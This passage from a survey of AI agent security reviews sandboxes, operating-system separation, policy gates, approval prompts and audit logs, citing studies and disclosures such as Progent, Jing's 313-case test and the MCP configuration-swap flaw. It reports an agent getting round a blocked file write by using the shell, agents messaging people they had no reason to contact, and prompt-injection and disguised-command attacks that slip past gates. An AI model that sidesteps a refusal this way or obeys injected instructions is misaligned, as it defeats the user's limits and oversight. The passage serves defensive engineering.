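OpenClaw and NemoClaw give the most useful comparison because they contain the same agent. NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper, stopped four of the five attacks on the agent's code, settings and secrets, but none of the attacks between the agent's parts. Inside the container, one add-on could still read another's private log and tamper with the agent's memory. A single sandbox protects the rest of the computer from the agent, but not the mail executor from the file executor.

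All four agents also sent messages through allowed channels to people they had no reason to contact. IronClaw's sandbox also doesn't cover tools from an MCP server, which matters for agents that operate many applications.

These results apply to the recommended settings and mostly to one model, Qwen3.5. Some attacks matter only when several people share an agent, and others require the user to install a malicious add-on first. The counts show which barriers were missing but don't measure how likely an attack would be.

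Pirch and colleagues compare agents with operating systems, as do Li, Huang and colleagues, though in a different way. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user and the agent program as the kernel, which must enforce the rules whatever that user requests. They left out coding agents because they considered them more tightly controlled. The write that went through Gemini CLI's shell suggests that coding agents aren't always more tightly controlled, at least in bypass mode.

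Li, Huang and colleagues treat the whole agent as an operating system and the model as its processor. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for them in current agents. Only 11 were present in essentially the same form, and 65 were missing. The experiments covered 25 mechanisms, so most of these verdicts come from documentation and argument. The total also counts a missing debugger the same as a missing privilege boundary, so the list is more useful for deciding what to build than for measuring risk.

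### What Windows, macOS and Android provide

Operating systems already separate accounts and applications, so an agent's developer doesn't have to build all of these limits from scratch. Operating systems differ in whether they treat an agent, or one of its executors, as a separate entity.

Microsoft began previewing separate accounts for agents in Windows 11 in late 2025. The feature is experimental and off unless an administrator enables it. An agent that uses it works in its own desktop session under a standard account, so Windows can apply ordinary file permissions to it and distinguish its actions from the user's. The preview let agents request access to common personal folders, such as Documents and Downloads. Each agent gets one account, so its mail and shell executors would still share that account unless the developer separated them further.

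macOS has long attached permissions to applications. A user can allow one program to read her calendar and refuse it her contacts, and she has to give separate consent before a program can control other applications through the accessibility system. But macOS generally treats a command that an application starts as part of that application. If the user lets her agent program read the Documents folder, its shell executor can usually read the folder too. Apple's stricter App Sandbox is compulsory for programs in the Mac App Store and optional for those distributed elsewhere.

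Android comes closest to the arrangement in OpenSSH. It gives each application its own account in the underlying Linux system, so a calendar application can't open a mail application's private files. Applications declare the permissions they need, and the user has to approve the sensitive ones. Android 16, released in 2025, introduced AppFunctions, which lets an application offer individual functions to an agent that has permission to call them.

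An Android agent with accessibility permission can bypass much of this separation by operating other applications through their windows, but it still can't open their private files.

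## Checking and approving an action before it runs

A sandbox may permit actions that the user doesn't want. To check for these, an agent needs a policy gate, which is code outside the model that allows each proposed action, blocks it, or refers it to a person.

### From proposal to effect

Suppose the user in the meetings example asks her agent to send the supplier an agenda for their call. With a gate in place, the request goes through five stages:

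1. *Proposal.* The planner names an action, "send file", and fills in the file, the recipient and the account to send from.
2. *Policy decision.* The gate compares these values with its rules. It can allow the action, refuse it or ask the user.
3. *Approval.* If the gate asks, the user sees the proposed action and answers. Silence counts as a refusal.
4. *Execution.* The executor checks that the decision applies to exactly this action, then sends the file.
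5. *Log entry.* The gate and the executor record the proposal, the decision and the result in a place the agent can't edit.

The broker can contain the gate that checks and approves actions, because every message between the planner and the executors already passes through the broker. Reading the message back afterwards shows whether it was sent as planned.

### Typed actions, shell commands and clicks

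A typed action has a name chosen from a fixed list and separate fields that each hold a defined kind of value. A rule for "send file" might allow sending files from the suppliers folder to people in the user's contacts, refuse to send anything from the budget folder, and ask the user about everything else. Ordinary code can apply this rule because it only has to check the file's location and the recipient's address.

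A shell command that sends the same file is a single line of text, and the gate has to work out what the shell will do with it. The line can refer to the file indirectly, combine several commands or start another program that does the sending. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a Python setup script, which can contain any code.

In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes trying to write such rules for Claude Code. The developer first listed permitted command patterns, but within a week these proved unreliable for commands made of several parts. The developer then allowed every shell command not on a list of forbidden ones. This stopped most of the interruptions, but such a list, like a filter that recognises only "rm", misses harmful commands it doesn't name.

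A mouse click gives the gate even less information, because the same click can open a message or delete it, depending on what is in the window. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that rules about clicks and keystrokes are therefore brittle. They describe ceLLMate, which checks the web requests that a browser agent's clicks produce, because those requests show more clearly what the agent is about to change. An agent that reads the accessibility tree can report that it is about to press a button labelled "Send", but the application's author chose that label, and the gate still has to determine which message is open.

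Non-visual agents that call functions therefore have a security advantage over agents that click, whether those agents read screenshots or the accessibility tree. They lose this advantage if the developer also gives them a general shell. A shell tool can have a formal schema too, but its one field accepts any command. If the gate blocks "send file", the planner can try to send the file through the shell.

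### Progent's rules for each task

The right rules depend on the task. An agent has to send mail to answer the supplier, but not to summarise the user's inbox. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate whose rules change as the task proceeds. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the values passed to it, and the gate blocks any call that no rule allows.

In an example of how Progent works, a user asks her agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. A language model writes the first policy from this request, which allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow the agent to read mail and post there. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model lets it post only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox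 to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send mail, so Progent blocks the call.

The model that updates the policy reads tool results, so an attacker may be able to manipulate it too. Progent therefore compares the calls allowed by the new policy, P′, with those allowed by the old one, P. The update takes effect automatically if it adds nothing:

P′ ⊆ P

An update that adds permissions needs approval. For the protection to hold, this must include updates that remove one permission and add another. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new permissions, so an attacker can't use persuasion to change the result.

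Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so the system required little attention from users there. Unlike a gate with fixed rules, Progent also needs a model to write and revise the policy.

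The remaining approvals can be difficult. Alice's list of jobs and the attacker's instruction both arrived by email, and both called for new permissions. Progent can refuse all such requests, but then the agent can't do Alice's jobs. It can accept them all, but then a manipulated update takes effect. Or it can ask a person, who has to know which email the user meant the agent to follow.

### Where rules are too loose or too strict

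A gate can work correctly and still allow harm that its rules don't cover. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules for tool calls. In one of its AgentDojo tests, an attack led the agent to email the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in her request. The written policy did not forbid this. In the banking tests, attackers diverted payments to people the user had paid before. A rule limiting payments to known recipients would allow these payments.

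Such a rule can also stop legitimate payments. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested one on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two recent models. The models resisted the attack without any defence, so the rule had almost nothing to prevent. But it blocked one legitimate payment, the first to a new recipient, and that alone reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. The sample was therefore too small to give a reliable rate.

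AgentDojo's score can also make a gate look worse than it is. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the benchmark counts some attacks as successful if the agent attempts the harmful call, even when the gate stops it. In the *NOMOS* messaging tests, one model's attack success rate was scored at 10.5% although no harmful call had run.

### A test of each layer on 313 cases

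In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested how much a policy gate and a sandbox each contribute. The study is a single-author preprint from September and covers one Windows computer. Its system has a planner, a gate with 17 fixed rules, an executor and an auditor that reviews the log. The gate's rules mainly protect files and system settings and, unlike Progent's, don't change with the user's task.

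The 313 cases include 54 ordinary operations, 74 openly dangerous ones and 122 dangerous ones disguised to get past the gate, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual way or using a different program for the same job. Another 31 cases change an action after approval or misuse the approval, and 32 introduce faults, such as a missing policy file.

Jing compared eight versions of the system. The main attack success rate covers 117 of the disguised operations, because the other five could not have run on any version. These are the five most informative versions:

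| Version | Successful attacks out of 117 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 (98.3%) | None |
| String gate | 51 (43.6%) | Rules for the text of commands, in a bundle of changes |
| Full policy layer | 36 (30.8%) | Typed actions, logging and other changes together |
| With a check of file contents | 36 (30.8%) | Only this check |
| With a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | Only the sandbox |

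Only the last two rows isolate the effect of a single protection. The contents check made no difference to these attacks because it is meant for a different problem. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past everything else. The case for typed actions still rests mostly on argument. The two earlier reductions each came from several changes, so they don't show how much typed actions helped. One version accepted only typed actions, and 4 of 18 attacks succeeded against it, but with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 45%.

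The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox would behave, not from running every attack. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of these, 66 gave a usable test, and 5 of the 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The close agreement is misleading, because the model also predicted that five of the 94 would have an effect, and none of those was among the five that did. Of the five that did, three deleted files inside the agent's permitted folder, one had an unclear result, and one deleted a file outside that folder, on another drive, where the sandbox did not restrict deletion.

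A direct comparison on the real system gives better evidence that the sandbox matters. Of 88 commands that Jing ran both with and without the sandbox, 45 had an effect only without it, and none had an effect only with it.

The final version refused 6 of the 54 ordinary operations (11.1%). The gate itself refused none of them. For example, it allowed the agent to write in the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the working folder. Giving the gate and the sandbox the same limits should remove some of these refusals.

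By another measure, the final version wrongly allowed 23% of dangerous operations, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous cases. Jing counted every question to the user as permission, assuming that an agent might approve its own request. A careful user would probably have refused some of these requests. But Jing also fixed faults that the benchmark had exposed and then tested the system on the same benchmark, so it may do worse against new attacks.

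Jing also tested three models without a gate, instructing them to require approval for dangerous actions. On a sample of 59 disguised operations, Claude Opus 5 permitted 90%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 95% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. These figures count a request for confirmation as permission, which is harsh because the models had been told to ask. But repeated runs all gave the same answer in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, so a user couldn't rely on being asked.

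### Approval for exact contents, usable once

Suppose the gate prompts the user to approve sending the agenda. She opens the file and approves, but another program replaces it before the executor sends it. The file name and recipient haven't changed, so an executor that checks only those will send the new file. This is the time-of-check to time-of-use problem again, with the user's approval as the check.

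The gate can prevent this by computing a digest of the file, a short value calculated from every byte, when it makes its decision. With a sound method, nobody can in practice make a different file with the same digest. The executor computes the digest again just before it acts and stops if the two values differ. It should also use the copy it checked, since the original could change after the check.

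Jing's first version compared only the description of the action. In two of seven end-to-end tests, the altered action deleted a decoy file. After the repair, none of the seven altered actions ran. In the larger benchmark, the contents check raised the number of blocked attacks from 19 to 28 of the 31 cases that tampered with an action or its approval (61.3% to 90.3%).

An approval should also expire once the executor has used it. Otherwise, permission to send the agenda once could let the agent send it repeatedly. An earlier version of Jing's system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and the single-use version blocked all of them. The executor itself records the use, so a failure in a later clean-up step can't make the approval valid again.

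### The approved MCP entry that later ran something else

Claude Code did not tie a user's approval of an MCP server to the exact command that starts it. A project can include a configuration file that lists servers and the command for each one. Belt found in *MCP Config Swap* that when a user approved a server, Claude Code stored only the server's name. If someone later changed the command under that name, Claude Code ran the new command with the user's privileges without asking again. Belt confirmed this in version 2.1.63.

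Anthropic did not treat the reported issue as a vulnerability. It argued that anyone who can change a project's configuration already has significant trust within the project.

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a related case that needs no earlier approval of the server. The researcher, Kev Breen, added a new server to a separate branch of a project, as an outsider might in a proposed change. A developer who had trusted the project months before switched to that branch to review it. When the developer opened Claude Code, it started the server's command immediately, before any request to the model. In the versions Belt examined, a server with a new name did trigger a question unless the user had approved all of the project's servers in advance. Different versions or settings may explain the discrepancy.

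Anthropic told Breen that the program was "working as designed". In its view, trust in a folder covers whatever the user later downloads into it, including other branches, as in Microsoft's editor VS Code. Breen agrees that the design works this way, but objects that trusting a project is different from trusting every change a stranger proposes to it, especially when opening the agent can run the stranger's code.

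Claude Code's folder prompt does little to help users understand what they are accepting. It has not mentioned MCP servers since version 2.1, according to *The TrustFall Vulnerability* (2026).

The security firm Mindgard reported the same problem to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026, and all three declined to treat it as a flaw. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* says OpenAI warned of approval fatigue if several tools asked about every change. Mindgard replies that these files rarely change, so most users would seldom be asked. Mindgard offers no measurements, but the argument is plausible for settings that start programs. Cursor fixed a nearly identical flaw in 2025. VS Code also asks for confirmation again when an MCP server's configuration changes, which weakens Anthropic's comparison.

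Breen, Belt and Mindgard all propose storing a digest of the configuration and asking the user for approval again if it changes. If a command in the configuration starts a script, the digest has to cover the script too, because an attacker can change the script without changing the command. Datadog Security Labs found this gap in Codex, where users review the exact definition of a hook (a command that runs at a set point in a session) but not the contents of the file it names. Mindgard's proposal includes such files. A command that downloads the latest version of a package can still run new code without any change on the user's disk, so the configuration also has to fix the package's version and contents.

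According to Anthropic's documentation, an organisation's administrator can set stricter limits by installing a fixed set of servers or filtering those that users add. Bughiu (2026) explains in *Fix* that this filter can match a server's launch command, and that once the filter lists any command, a local server can no longer be allowed by name alone. Claude Code can therefore already tie permission to a command, though not in the approvals that Belt tested.

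### What the user has to see

If the user has no window to watch, the approval prompt may be all she sees of an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on one line.

Even checking the exact command or function call may not be enough to catch a harmful action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to send her auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

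They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact values of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
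| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Giving people more information seems to have helped, but they still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests with the best prompt. After adjustment, stating the combined effect did about 8 percentage points better than showing the plain log, but this benefit is uncertain because the results are also compatible with it doing 4 points worse. In cases that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of these two prompts.

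Before the agent sends the agenda, the approval prompt should therefore show the sending account, the recipient, the file and where its contents came from, next to the user's own instruction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests showing whether the user could undo the action.

The planner should not write the approval prompt, because a planner manipulated by a hostile email may describe a budget file as an agenda. Hossain and colleagues instead take the details from a recorder that observes the actual calls and their effects, and they let the user open the records behind each statement. The attacker may still control some of the text shown, such as a file's name, so the prompt must clearly mark that text as data. The summary can also be wrong, and Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people would notice.

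### When approval becomes a habit

Half the requests in that experiment were harmful, but in ordinary use nearly all requests are legitimate, so people may stop reading them. The developer in *Stop asking me* saw the same harmless request fourteen times during a software release. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems, of which 105 involved the user's review of the agent's actions. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both.

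*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments. Growing trust in good code could partly explain this, but the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, which fits declining attention better. Code review takes longer than answering a prompt, so the figure doesn't apply directly to approval prompts. The study still suggests that an agent program shouldn't treat a long series of approvals as evidence that the user wants it to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* draws the same conclusion, because people also approve out of fatigue or pressure to finish.

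The gate can ask fewer questions by deciding the clear cases automatically. Hossain and colleagues tested their recorder as an automatic gate with two small models. The gate traced which files came from which sources and blocked any action that broke the user's limits or lacked enough evidence. The number of runs with harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. With each model, the agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest sending actions that lack evidence to a person, with a note of what is missing.

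The gate depends on complete records, however. When the researchers hid some events, it detected 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%.

If the user refuses to send report.csv because it contains full invoices, the planner may still copy the data into another file or paste it into a message. This can happen without an attacker, as when Gemini CLI's model wrote a file through the shell after the file tool rejected the write. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that users may object to the purpose of an action, not just to one way of doing it. The gate should therefore record what the user refused, in this case sending the invoice data outside, and check later calls against it.

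### Logs that lose entries

The gate needs a reliable log to enforce earlier refusals and detect approvals that have already been used. The user also needs the log to find out what the agent did, because she had no window in which to watch it. Jing's log records each action's decision, execution, result and closing. It was complete when the benchmark ran one action at a time.

An agent with several executors may write several log entries at once. When two processes wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.66% of entries disappeared. The loss rose to 21.93% with four processes and 31.32% with eight. Some entries were also damaged, and the software skipped those lines without reporting them. A missing entry could hide a harmful action or make a used approval look unused.

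Jing fixed the loss by letting only one process write at a time and making it wait until the entry was on the disk. In tests with up to eight processes, no entries disappeared, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. A separate check now counts damaged lines.

Searching the log can also slow the agent down. With 50,000 entries, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds, because the program read the file from the beginning. Reading from the end reduced this to less than one millisecond. Finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds, so someone who repeatedly requested old approvals could slow the gate.

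If the gate can't read its policy or write to its log, it should block the action. Jing's system did so in 87.5% of the cases with deliberate faults.
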